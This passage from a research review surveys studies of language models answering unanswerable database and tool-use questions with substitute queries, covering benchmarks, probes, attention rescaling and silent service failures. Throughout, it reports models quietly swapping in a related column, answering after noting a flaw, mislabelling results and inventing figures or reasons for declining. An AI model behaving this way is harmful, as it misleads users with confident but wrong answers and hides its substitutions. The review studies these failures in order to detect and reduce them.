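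The closest direct evidence comes from data analysis. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 1,205 unanswerable tasks by taking answerable questions about spreadsheets and similar files, then removing necessary data or adding conflicting data. They gave these tasks to eight models that could write and run code. GPT-5.5 did best, but it raised no valid objection in about two thirds of the tasks. The other models raised none in 80% to 96%.

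After reading failures, Shi and colleagues described a "path-following bias". Once a model finds a procedure that runs, it tends to continue without checking that the data support the result. The models also objected less when the procedure needed no change. On a scale where always objecting scores 100% and objecting but answering anyway earns half credit, they averaged 16.5% when data were missing and 0.5% when data conflicted. Conflicting data often leave the original code runnable, whereas a missing column may force the model to look for a substitute. This fits the idea of a fallback, but the model could have worked out the procedure for the task rather than remembered it.

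Riddles offer better evidence about memorisation. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on well-known riddles and on altered versions that look like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. The more strongly a model had memorised a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, made similar changes to simple arithmetic and reasoning problems. In one problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive away from each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. They never will, but the standard solution for cars driving towards each other, 300/(60 + 70), gives about 2.3 hours. Like a substitute program, that calculation uses real values and would be correct for a slightly different question. On average, leading models of early 2025 scored 52 percentage points lower on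 the altered problems. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of failure in eleven models. Models can evidently reuse a memorised solution after a condition has changed, though none of these puzzles involves a schema.

In SQL itself, models' habits seem less consistent. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested four models on ambiguous requests, each of which had two correct queries. Some requests left open whether to return every row that tied for a place or just one. Others left open whether to count rows or distinct people. In 76% to 91% of the cases where a model's main answer was one of the two correct queries, it was the version that benchmark authors usually prefer. That version is also the simpler SQL, so the result could reflect a preference for short queries.

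The preference reversed on BIRD's own questions about ties and counting, where the models gave the benchmark's answer 37 times and the alternative 90 times. When asked for the tallest superhero, for example, all four models returned the two who tie, while BIRD's answer lists only one. If the models simply followed the most familiar pattern, they should have done so on both sets.

### Right answers to misread questions

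A substitute program can also be described by the question it does answer. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, argue that a model which fails to abstain has misread the user's question, q, as a different question, q\*, and answered q\*. In the notation for database questions, f(q, D, K) is empty, but the model's query belongs to f(q\*, D, K). For the query about attendance capacity, q\* would be a question about average attendance.

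The more common view is that the model understands the question but lacks the knowledge to answer it. In that case, the model should be unsure of its answer, and a system can decline when confidence is low. But a model that has misread the question may be very confident, because q\* can be an easy question with a clear answer, so the system has to compare q\* with q instead.

Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for most missing columns, since the schema is normally in the prompt. It is a better explanation when the question depends on outside facts or a column has an obscure abbreviated name.

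Gourabathina and colleagues turned their account into a method called trace inversion:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and answers the question.
2. The model then sees only the reasoning and reconstructs the question from it.
3. Three separate checks compare the reconstruction with the original question, and the system declines if a majority find a mismatch.

One test question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The description doesn't include that information. The method used the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reconstruct a question about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which invites a guess based on a stereotype.

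The method was better than five others at deciding when to abstain in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. Its accuracy was 3 to 7 percentage points lower on datasets that included unanswerable questions than on similar datasets without them, while the other methods' accuracy was 14 to 20 points lower on average.

These results show that comparing the two questions is useful, but they don't show that a misreading caused the error. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and a mistake late in the reasoning could also distort the reconstructed question. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and reading, but not SQL.

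The account also risks being true by definition. Any program that runs answers some question, so one can always describe a wrong program as the right answer to a misread question. The account explains something only if the model had the wrong question in mind before it wrote the program. Misreading can't fully explain the 4,279 PremiseSQL responses in which the model named the flaw and answered anyway (about 12% of the failures on which both graders agreed), because the model had understood the problem and still substituted another question.

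Trace inversion might miss such responses. If the reasoning begins by stating that the user wants *serious* allergies and that the table doesn't record severity, the reconstructed question could match the original perfectly, even though the query counts every allergy.

Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between what models can do and what they report. Each of their 204 ambiguous requests had a specific version for each of its two meanings. When a model left out one of the two correct queries, it could write that query in 72% to 94% of cases if asked for it directly, so most omissions were not due to a lack of ability. This finding applies only partly to unanswerable requests, because writing a second query is a different skill from noticing that no query is correct.

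### Guesses a helpful person might make

It may be unfair to call all of these programs failures. When people are asked a question that is slightly off, they often answer it anyway, as when a colleague who can't find the exact figure gives the nearest one. On this view, interpreting "person" as "actor" is helpful, and a benchmark that counts only a refusal as correct penalises a sensible answer.

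The objection is strong for ambiguous questions. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks for the average rental price per day of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. All four models averaged the daily prices, which is a reasonable choice, and two mentioned that there was a choice. Benchmarks can be too strict in such cases. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid interpretations, accepting both raised the models' accuracy from 25% to 57%.

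No guess at the answer to an unanswerable question can be correct, but a related figure may still help. Whether it does depends partly on what the user is told, as two responses to the PremiseSQL question about a patient's serious allergies show.

GPT-5.4 included an explanation that severity was missing and that it had counted every allergy. If the count is four, the user learns that at most four of the recorded allergies are serious, and knows what to look up next. A helpful person might well have done the same, so the objection holds here, as long as the user sees the explanation.

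Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not disclose that severity was missing. It called the question answerable and searched the descriptions for two words:

`DESCRIPTION LIKE '%serious%' OR DESCRIPTION LIKE '%severe%'`

If the descriptions only name the allergy, as in "allergy to nuts", the query returns a count of zero. The user may conclude that the patient has no serious allergies, which could be dangerous. A helpful person might reasonably try the same search, but would surely mention that nobody had recorded severity rather than present the zero as the answer.

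Even a disclosed guess can be unreasonable. Another PremiseSQL question is how many tweets people are likely to post next Wednesday. LLaMA 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both counted all the past tweets marked "Wednesday", though DeepSeek's output included a warning that the data couldn't support a forecast. A total over many Wednesdays is a bad estimate for one, and a person would have divided it by the number of weeks. DeepSeek's query also named the result `likely_tweets`, so a user who saw only the table would see that false label and miss the warning.

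Yan and colleagues tested whether models had charitably read the changes in the altered puzzles as typing errors. They told the models that the problems were correct and instructed them to follow the exact wording. The average gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 to 47 points. The instruction may have been counterproductive for the problems with no solution, because calling a problem correct could imply that it has one. Even so, reading the changes as typing errors seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

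A helpful person would also mention the substitution, but models usually don't. Shi and colleagues counted answers in which the model recognised a problem with the data but still gave a speculative or substitute result. GPT-5.5 did this in 20% of the unanswerable tasks from one source and 10% of those from the other, and raised no valid objection in 67% and 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 8% and 1%, and raised no valid objection in 88% and 94%.

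## Experiments on what triggers the behaviour and on what the model represents internally

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, found that models are far more likely to call a useless tool when the user's details fit its parameters. For example, a user might ask whether *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store when the only available tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games. The tool can't help, but the request supplies values for both of its parameters, a game title and a region.

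A request and a tool are structurally aligned when every detail in the request has a parameter to go into and every parameter gets a detail. Tests of whether models reject unsuitable tools often pair requests with tools at random, so the tool usually has the wrong parameters as well as the wrong purpose, and a model can pass by detecting either problem.

### Tools with the right parameters and the wrong purpose

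Liu and colleagues built SABEval, a dataset in which each tool's parameters fit the request but its purpose does not. They turned tools from existing benchmarks into 101 templates, such as a tool that looks up a certain kind of athlete by name. Filling in "basketball" or "cricket" gives sibling tools with identical parameters. GPT-4o wrote requests for each tool, and the researchers paired these requests with siblings of the right tools. In all 5,050 pairs, any call by the tested model is a mistake.

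They made four more versions of the dataset to vary the degree of fit, adding one to four parameters to each tool and the matching details to each request. They counted a call whenever the model's most likely first token was the one that opens a tool call.

| Model | Random tool | Fitting tool | Fitting tool with four more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
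| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

A test with random tools would have rated all five models as nearly perfect.

ToolACE and Watt-Tool are both versions of Llama 3.1 8B that developers trained further to call tools, but ToolACE called fitting tools about four times as often as Watt-Tool. Liu and colleagues did not establish whether the habit comes from pretraining or from tool training. The gap between the two models suggests that tool training can at least strengthen or weaken it.

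#### Changing one parameter

Extra parameters also make the tool description and the request longer, so length might explain part of the rise. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues kept the request and the tool's purpose fixed and changed only the list of parameters. In the Nintendo example, the changes are:

- **Addition.** The tool also requires a parameter for whether to include add-on content, which the user didn't mention.
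- **Removal.** The tool loses its region parameter, so "Canadian" has nowhere to go.
- **Substitution.** The add-on parameter replaces the region parameter, so the tool has both problems.

They made these changes to the version of the dataset with one extra parameter. The rates of wrong calls were:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60.4% | 53.4% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
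| Addition | 52.9% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Removal | 33.8% | 26.1% | 35.3% | 41.5% |
| Substitution | 32.1% | 23.2% | 29.9% | 34.5% |

The tool is equally useless in every row, so a model that judged only the tool's purpose would call it equally often. The researchers changed only the parameters, which must therefore have caused the difference. Substitution had an even larger effect on Watt-Tool, whose rate fell by 83%.

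Removal is the cleanest of the three tests. Addition and substitution leave a required parameter without a value, which gives the model a separate reason not to call the tool. After removal, the tool needs only values the user provided, and the call rate still fell by 21 to 27 points.

Most of that fall seems to come from having one fewer matching detail. After removal, a tool matches as many details as it did in the original dataset, where the three smaller Qwen models called it 34% to 42% of the time. Their rates after removal were only six to eight percentage points lower, so the leftover "Canadian" could explain at most that difference.

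Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models were just responding to shared words. In one example, a user wants hiking shoes for men with overpronation, and the tool takes a foot condition and a gender and recommends sandals. They deleted the gender parameter and changed the tool's description to say that it recommends *male* sandals. Changes like this made the descriptions more similar to the requests, but the models called the tools less often. Qwen3-4B's call rate had fallen from 89.8% to 65.1% by the time four parameters had been moved into the description.

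Shared words therefore can't fully explain the main result, though they may contribute to it. A tool that has lost four parameters this way has as many left to fill as a tool in the original dataset, where Qwen3-4B's rate was only 40.0%.

#### Reasoning, size and instructions

Those tests had Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. On a sample of 250 pairs, switching it on cut wrong calls from 47.2% to 30.8% for the 8B model and from 50.8% to 29.2% for the 14B model. Substituting one parameter still roughly halved the remaining errors, to 15.6% and 14.0%.

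The largest of the four Qwen models, at 32B parameters, had the highest rate of the behaviour. But a 32B model is small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues tested none of the leading closed models.

Telling the Qwen models to point out when no tool was suitable lowered their rates of wrong calls on the original dataset from 30–41% to 20–27%. The standard prompts for ToolACE and Watt-Tool already include such an instruction, yet ToolACE still made wrong calls 40.7% of the time. Adding a full worked example of a correct refusal raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 30.4% to 63.7%, while a short description of the same idea made no difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that seeing another complete tool definition made the model more influenced by matching parameters, but they tried only one example, which may just have been a bad one.

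SABEval contains no database questions, but the question about singers who died of covid in 2021 has the same form, since "2021" fits a column called `year` that records something else. Researchers could run a similar experiment by renaming `year` to `first_album_year`, or removing it, and checking whether the model still writes a query.

### Two pathways inside the model

Liu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce these calls. They examined attention, the mechanism that passes information from one position in the text to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has weights that set how much one position draws on another.

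They measured how strongly a model leaned towards a call by

m = log P(call) − log P(refusal)

where P(call) is the probability of the token that opens a tool call, and P(refusal) is the probability of the likeliest token that usually begins a refusal, such as "I". The importance of an attention weight α is the amount by which m would change if the weight were zero. Computing this separately for every weight would take too long, so they used the approximation α · ∂m/∂α, which gives all the values at once.

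An important weight might do something unrelated to the choice of tool, so they compared pairs of cases. To find weights that check meaning, they compared requests where the model had declined the wrong tool with the same requests plus the right tool, reversing the sign of m to measure the tendency to refuse. To find weights that match structure, they compared wrong calls with cases where substituting a parameter had made the model decline. They kept only the weights with the largest differences, 23 for each pathway in Qwen3-8B.

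When Qwen3-8B made a wrong tool call, the structural pathway was stronger and the semantic one weaker than when it declined. The structural pathway drew heavily on the part of the prompt that explains how to format a tool call in the Qwen models, but not in ToolACE or Watt-Tool.

Next, they multiplied the weights in the semantic pathway by factors of 1.1 to 1.5 and those in the structural pathway by factors of 0.5 to 0.9. They tested this on tools from templates that they hadn't used to find the pathways.

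| Model | Wrong calls, original dataset | After rescaling | Wrong calls, four more parameters | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6% | 8.3% | 89.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.4% | 4.3% | 82.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4% | 5.6% | 91.0% | 21.2% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 38.0% | 3.4% | 68.0% | 11.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 8.7% | 2.5% | 39.5% | 12.7% |

Liu and colleagues had selected these weights for their influence on the choice between calling and refusing, so some effect was to be expected. More impressively, the effect carried over to new tools and correct calls barely changed. On a separate benchmark where a call was needed, no score changed by more than four points, so the models hadn't simply become reluctant to use tools.

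The label "semantic" is still an interpretation. The comparison shows that these weights matter more when the tool is wrong than when it is right, but it does not show how the model distinguishes the two cases.

### Constrained decoding when refusal is allowed

Constrained decoding rules out refusal if the grammar has no way to decline. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026; not the Lee behind TrustSQL) tested what happens when the grammar does include a refusal. The model had to name one of ten tools or answer "None".

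There were 200 requests, each in two versions, one with a suitable tool among the ten and one without. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied. Lee ran three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean, using the same prompt under three conditions:

- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **One line:** the software stopped the model at the end of its first line.
- **Constrained:** the model had one line and could write only a tool's name or "None".

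The table shows how often the model correctly declined when no tool was suitable.

| Model | Language | Free | One line | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% |

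Compared with free generation, the constraint lowered correct abstention by 9 to 30 points in four of the six cases and made no clear difference in the other two. It raised accuracy in all six cases when a suitable tool was available. The constraint had mostly made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not one was suitable.

The Korean results for the smallest model show why the one-line condition was necessary. Stopping the model after one line lowered its score by 20 points, and adding the constraint raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free and constrained output would have missed both effects, because those scores differ by just 0.5 points.

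That recovery probably doesn't reflect better judgement. Across the experiment, the constraint turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions, and 545 of those had contained no readable answer. None had been a correct decision that the scoring rule rejected.

#### Does lost probability predict lost refusals?

In theory, the constraint should do the most damage when the model puts a lot of probability on tokens that the constraint blocks. Lee measured this probability for the first token of each answer. In the two larger models, abstentions with a higher probability on blocked tokens were more likely to turn into tool calls under the constraint, but in the smallest model they weren't.

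Even in the larger models, the relationship was uneven. For Qwen3-4B in English, the constraint broke at most 11% of abstentions when the blocked probability was under 0.15, and 71% when it was above 0.26. In Korean, it broke only 13% when the probability was above 0.26. Lee's prediction that the constraint would break more Korean abstentions than English ones also failed.

These models are very small, and Lee gave them plain text to continue instead of the chat format that products normally use. The same models wrote far fewer unreadable answers in chat format, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real systems.

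A constraint can have the opposite effect. Lee cites a 2026 study by Li, Zhang and Lv in which open models stopped calling tools altogether because the constraint blocked the bracket that opens a tool call.

### Valid outputs with the wrong contents

Another prediction was that constraints would replace visible errors with wrong outputs that run. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models, each with under 2 billion parameters, on short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. The answers had to be in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. In one condition the prompt only asked for JSON, and in the other the software enforced it.

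| Output | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | 0.0% |

Almost all the invalid outputs were replaced by valid but wrong ones. A program that checks only the format would report a large improvement, although the share of usable correct answers fell slightly. Some of the invalid outputs had contained the right answer, and if those are counted as correct, accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

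Ray also asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calls to a calendar tool. Every output was valid with or without enforcement, but accuracy dropped from 91.5% to 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, the only mistake was the meeting's length. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a call for 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

Enforcement can also raise accuracy. SmolLM2, one of Ray's three models, became more accurate because its unconstrained output was so often malformed. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, which used only 14 tasks, Chavan (2026) found that enforcement raised content accuracy in four of five small models and left the fifth at or near a perfect score. Accuracy rose partly because the constraint stopped models from writing prices as text where the format needed numbers.

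Constraining a model's output couldn't fix what the model had left out. One of Chavan's tasks required the model to search the web and then send an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without the constraint. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls under one of the two constraint systems, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

The three studies partly support the theory. A constraint can make a model refuse less often even when refusing is allowed, and it can turn an output that would have failed into one that runs but is wrong. But Ray and Chavan used only tasks with a correct answer, and none of the studies involved SQL or a large model.

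### Reading answerability from the model's activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict something about the prompt. Training the probe does not change the language model.

Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRefusal*, trained probes to predict whether a database question is answerable before the model writes any SQL. (They count ambiguous questions as unanswerable.) They report F1, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged questions that were right to flag, and recall, R, is the share of questions needing a flag that got one:

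F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The probes averaged 88.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 88.8% on Qwen3-8B, but the four datasets behind these averages differ a lot.

| Dataset | Contents | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Enterprise | Chinese business questions, not public | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| AMBROSIA | Clear and ambiguous database questions | 80.2% | 80.9% |
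| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension, without SQL | 86.6% | 88.6% |
| TriageSQL | Answerable and unanswerable database questions | 87.7% | 87.1% |

On the two public datasets about databases, the average is about 84% for each model.

F1 can also make a probe look better than it is. On TriageSQL, the Qwen3-8B probe had 99.8% recall, 77.2% precision and 85.0% accuracy. These figures imply that about half of the test questions needed a flag and that the probe wrongly flagged about 30% of the rest. Flagging every question in such a test would give an F1 of about 67%.

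#### Whether the model needs a tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used probes to predict whether a model needs a tool at all, not whether the available tool is suitable. Their tasks range from simple sums to arithmetic with numbers in the trillions, and from the capital of France to facts about invented places. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one.

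Their measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. Across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. An AUROC of 0.89 isn't comparable to an F1 of 89%, because F1 also depends on the threshold for a positive prediction and on how common positives are.

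The probe for Qwen3-4B also worked to some extent on six other sets of questions, scoring between 0.67 and 0.80 when Sun and colleagues applied it without retraining it.

### Does a successful probe show that the model knows?

Sun and colleagues conclude that models "already know when tools are needed" but fail to act on that knowledge. A probe alone cannot show this. The schema and the question are both in the prompt, so the activations hold enough information to work out whether a column is missing. A powerful probe could work this out itself, even if the model had not.

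This is a serious concern for LatentRefusal, whose probe is a small neural network with 19 million parameters, designed to detect mismatches between question and schema. When Ren and colleagues replaced it with a linear classifier, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, F1 on TriageSQL fell from 87.1% to 70.4%, barely better than flagging everything. The full probe also scored nearly as well on an early layer (85.4%), where the language model has done little of its processing, as on a middle one (87.1%). Both results suggest that the probe did much of the comparison itself.

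The weak linear result doesn't prove that the model failed to notice the mismatch. The cue may affect only a few tokens, and a simple classifier could miss it among the activations for a long schema. But Ren and colleagues report that their full probe also sometimes misses a column with a similar but incorrect meaning, such as revenue instead of gross profit. Attendance and attendance capacity are similarly close in meaning.

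The tool-necessity probe is linear, so the model's activations must already represent whether a task needs a tool in a fairly simple form. But they might instead represent how difficult the task looks. For example, a number in the trillions is easy to spot, and tasks with such numbers usually need a tool. The probe still scored at least 0.83 among tasks of the same difficulty level, which is some evidence against this explanation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule it out.

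Even a clear internal signal might play no part in the model's decisions. Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's response, stating whether the model needed a tool. Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The result shows that the probe's predictions are useful, but not that the model was using the same information, because the sentence came from outside the model.

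Changing the internal signal directly is a better test, and Liu and colleagues did this in their rescaling experiment. Strengthening the weights that seemed to check meaning reduced wrong calls, so the models appear to use some information about whether a tool is suitable. A similar experiment on text-to-SQL would strengthen the activations a probe relies on and test whether the model declined more questions about missing columns. Ren and colleagues didn't try this, and they had to retrain their probe for each new subject.

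Sometimes a model's output shows that it detected a problem, so no probe is needed. In PremiseSQL, for example, models named a flaw and wrote the query anyway. Models can also report some of what a probe finds. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve a task without tools and used its answer to control its tool calls. It got 87.1% of tasks right this way, compared with 90.4% using the probe and about the same number of calls.

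### Whether reasoning helps models decline

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning training made models worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions, though reasoning before answering might have helped them act on problems they noticed. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as ones that contained false assumptions or left out facts needed for the answer. None of the questions involved writing a query.

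Two models trained to reason step by step abstained correctly 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Allowing one of them to reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

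*AbstentionBench* also has evidence on whether rewards cause guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of open models saved at successive stages of training. The first two stages, which used example responses and then human preferences, mostly improved abstention. The last stage rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, and abstention fell. This fits the scoring argument, but the last stage also added practice on mathematics and following instructions. A stronger test would repeat the last stage with a reward for justified refusals.

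The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, and newer results on reasoning are more mixed. In SABEval, switching on reasoning reduced wrong calls by about a third for Qwen3-8B and by more than 40% for Qwen3-14B. The two findings are compatible because SABEval compared each model with reasoning on and off, while *AbstentionBench* compared models with different training. A model's training could make it less likely to decline overall but still better at declining with reasoning on than off.

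When Sun and colleagues prompted models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the Qwen models made fewer unnecessary calls but also skipped some they needed. The two Llama models almost stopped calling tools. They wrote that they would use one but then never produced a valid call, and the 8B model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

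## What happens when the program is run and its result shown to a user

A user who asks for the average attendance capacity and sees only the result, 640, can't tell that the query used the column `Attendance`. The model may even have noted that the database doesn't record capacity, but the user won't see that note unless the software shows it.

### How a run removes the signs of error

In a text-to-SQL system that replies in sentences, the signs disappear one step at a time:

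1. The software extracts the query from the model's output. Any reasons or doubts that the model wrote down stay behind, unless a developer has decided to show them.
2. The engine checks every name against the schema. A query for `attendance_capacity` stops here with an error, while one that uses `Attendance` passes. The only wrong queries left are those that look normal.
3. The engine returns a value under a column heading. Some engines use `AVG(Attendance)` as the heading, which still shows what the query averaged. PostgreSQL, a widely used engine, shortens this to `avg`, and a model can also choose its own heading, such as `average_capacity`.
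4. A model writes a sentence around the value, and the heading disappears too.

The result of the third step depends on the form of the query, and several common forms return something believable even when they fit the question badly. *Know What I don’t Know* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from its study of questions that a commercial text-to-SQL product had failed to answer properly. One was a request for car models by sales, but the table listed only brands. The other was a request for the number of private hospitals, but the table had no such category. The queries below are adapted from these examples and from the orchestra database.

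| Request | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average attendance capacity | `SELECT AVG(Attendance) FROM show;` | 640 |
| Best-selling car model | `SELECT Brand FROM cars ORDER BY Sales DESC LIMIT 1;` | Toyota |
| Number of private hospitals | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM hospitals WHERE Category = 'Private';` | 0 |
| Benefits paid to private hospitals | `SELECT SUM(BenefitsPaid) FROM hospitals WHERE Category = 'Private';` | null |

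An average can be computed from a single number. The second query sorts the table and takes the first row, so it returns a brand as long as the table has any rows. If the sales column were completely blank, that brand would be arbitrary.

A count over no matching rows returns 0, which reads as a fact about hospitals even if the table was never meant to cover private ones. A sum over no rows returns null, SQL's marker for a missing value. Null is the only one of the four results that looks odd, and users often don't see it. Some tools display it as a blank cell, and a query that uses `COALESCE(SUM(BenefitsPaid), 0)`, a common way to tidy up reports, returns 0 instead.

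Small changes in a query's form can also make a problem easier to notice. If the third query had used `GROUP BY` to count hospitals in each state, the engine would have returned an empty table instead of 0. The question and the missing category would be the same, but the user would be more likely to suspect a problem.

### Turning the value into a sentence

In some systems, the model that writes the reply receives only the user's request and the returned data, which for the car question would be "best-selling car model" and "Toyota". Many other systems also give the model the query, so it can detect the mismatch and warn the user. Without a warning, the reply may contain the value but nothing about the query. A reader who knows cars will see that Toyota isn't a model, but nobody could tell from "The average attendance capacity is 640" that 640 is an attendance figure.

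*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes the same pattern in software that lets people ask questions about company data in a chat. According to the paper, the model's mistake is to choose the wrong column, relationship or definition and then do correct arithmetic with it. It rarely makes up the number.

The reply can also omit a limitation of the data. In an example from *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them to the user as "the records".

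Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how a model replies when a tool returns data that can't support an answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, for facts such as an account balance, forced it to call a tool, and made the tool return something unusable. The prompt told the model to base its answer on the returned value. They counted a reply as dishonest if it asserted a value the data didn't support, or if it declined to answer but gave a made-up reason.

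| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error message | 0.0% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

The model was completely reliable when the tool reported an error, and fairly reliable when the result was empty. It did worst when the result had something where the answer should be. Across all the conditions they tested, Sethi and colleagues found only one reply in 5,111 that gave a value with a warning.

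These requests did have answers, but the tool failed to return them. A substitute program is probably harder for the model to catch because it returns an ordinary number, such as 640, which has no visible defect, unlike a blacked-out balance.

Developers can present the result in different ways. Saxer and colleagues' interface shows the query and the result table next to the short answer. Some systems don't give the model the returned values, which prevents it from misstating them but doesn't correct a value that is already wrong.

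### Repairing errors until the query runs

Many systems try to fix failed queries, which can turn a visible error into a silent one. Saxer and colleagues tested one such system with Llama 3.3. Whenever the database returned an error, the software sent it back to the model and asked for a corrected query, up to three times.

On the 99 answerable questions, the loop removed the database errors but increased the number of incorrect results. Evidently, at least some queries that had failed with an error message then ran but returned the wrong data. A user would see fewer error messages and might reasonably conclude that the system had improved.

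Saxer and colleagues didn't report how the loop handles unanswerable questions. No correct query exists for them, so the loop can end only in another error, a refusal or a substitute program. The repair message contains a request for a corrected query but no mention of refusing. If the first query used `attendance_capacity` and the engine returned an error because that column doesn't exist, the easiest correction is to use `Attendance`.

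The same error message is also good evidence that the question has no answer. When a column is unknown, a loop could check whether the database holds the information at all, instead of assuming the name is misspelled.

### Services that ignore part of the request

A database engine at least runs the query it receives. Some online services accept a call, ignore part of it and report success. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, tested this on commercial services that other software can call over the web. (This is a different Li from the one who studied query templates.)

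One service searches for people by seniority and employer size. The four calls below differ only in how they express those two conditions, and the service reported success for all four.

| Seniority | Number of employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The first call is correct because this service takes the range 51 to 200 written with a comma. In the second call, the service doesn't recognise `vice_president` and returns zero instead of an error. In the third, it doesn't recognise the hyphen. The count is the same as when the caller gives no range, so the service must have dropped the company-size condition and counted people from companies of every size.

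A careful user might question the zero but would have no reason to suspect 160,884. Here the model could write a reasonable call and still get the answer to a different question, because the service changed the query after receiving it.

#### When services fail silently

Li and colleagues made 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors, using changes that a language model might plausibly make, such as a synonym or a different date format. What mattered most was where the vendor had stated the rules for valid values. If the rules appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 altered calls failed silently. If they were in the machine-readable schema, none of 111 did. (These totals leave out changes that the service interpreted correctly.)

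All the calls went through Monid, an intermediary that checks them against the schema before passing them on, and Monid itself rejected 110 of the 111. This makes the contrast a little less impressive, because it shows that automatic checks work when there is a rule to check, not that some vendors are more careful than others. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They also tested only cheap services available through it, so 44 out of 61 isn't an estimate for services in general.

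The conditions for this kind of failure are common, though. Li and colleagues also examined 2,501 public descriptions of web services, and 40.1% had at least one rule that appeared only in prose.

#### What agents told the user

They then gave twelve models ordinary tasks with these services. One parameter took the name of a department, and its description gave a single example, "executive". In all 88 attempts that could be scored, the models chose a value that the service didn't accept. When a description listed every permitted value, models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. When the list of departments was added to the machine-readable schema, they failed in none of 89 attempts.

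In 94 conversations, the model's last call returned no rows. The models had tried a different value in only 11 of these, and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 conversations, they told the user there were no matches, and in 28% they did so without any hedge. In another 12% they made up a figure. One answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a number that didn't come from the service.

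Some of these requests may have been unanswerable. The researchers found that the service accepts department names including `it`, `product` and `research`, but they found none for engineering. They were guessing at names, so they may have missed one.

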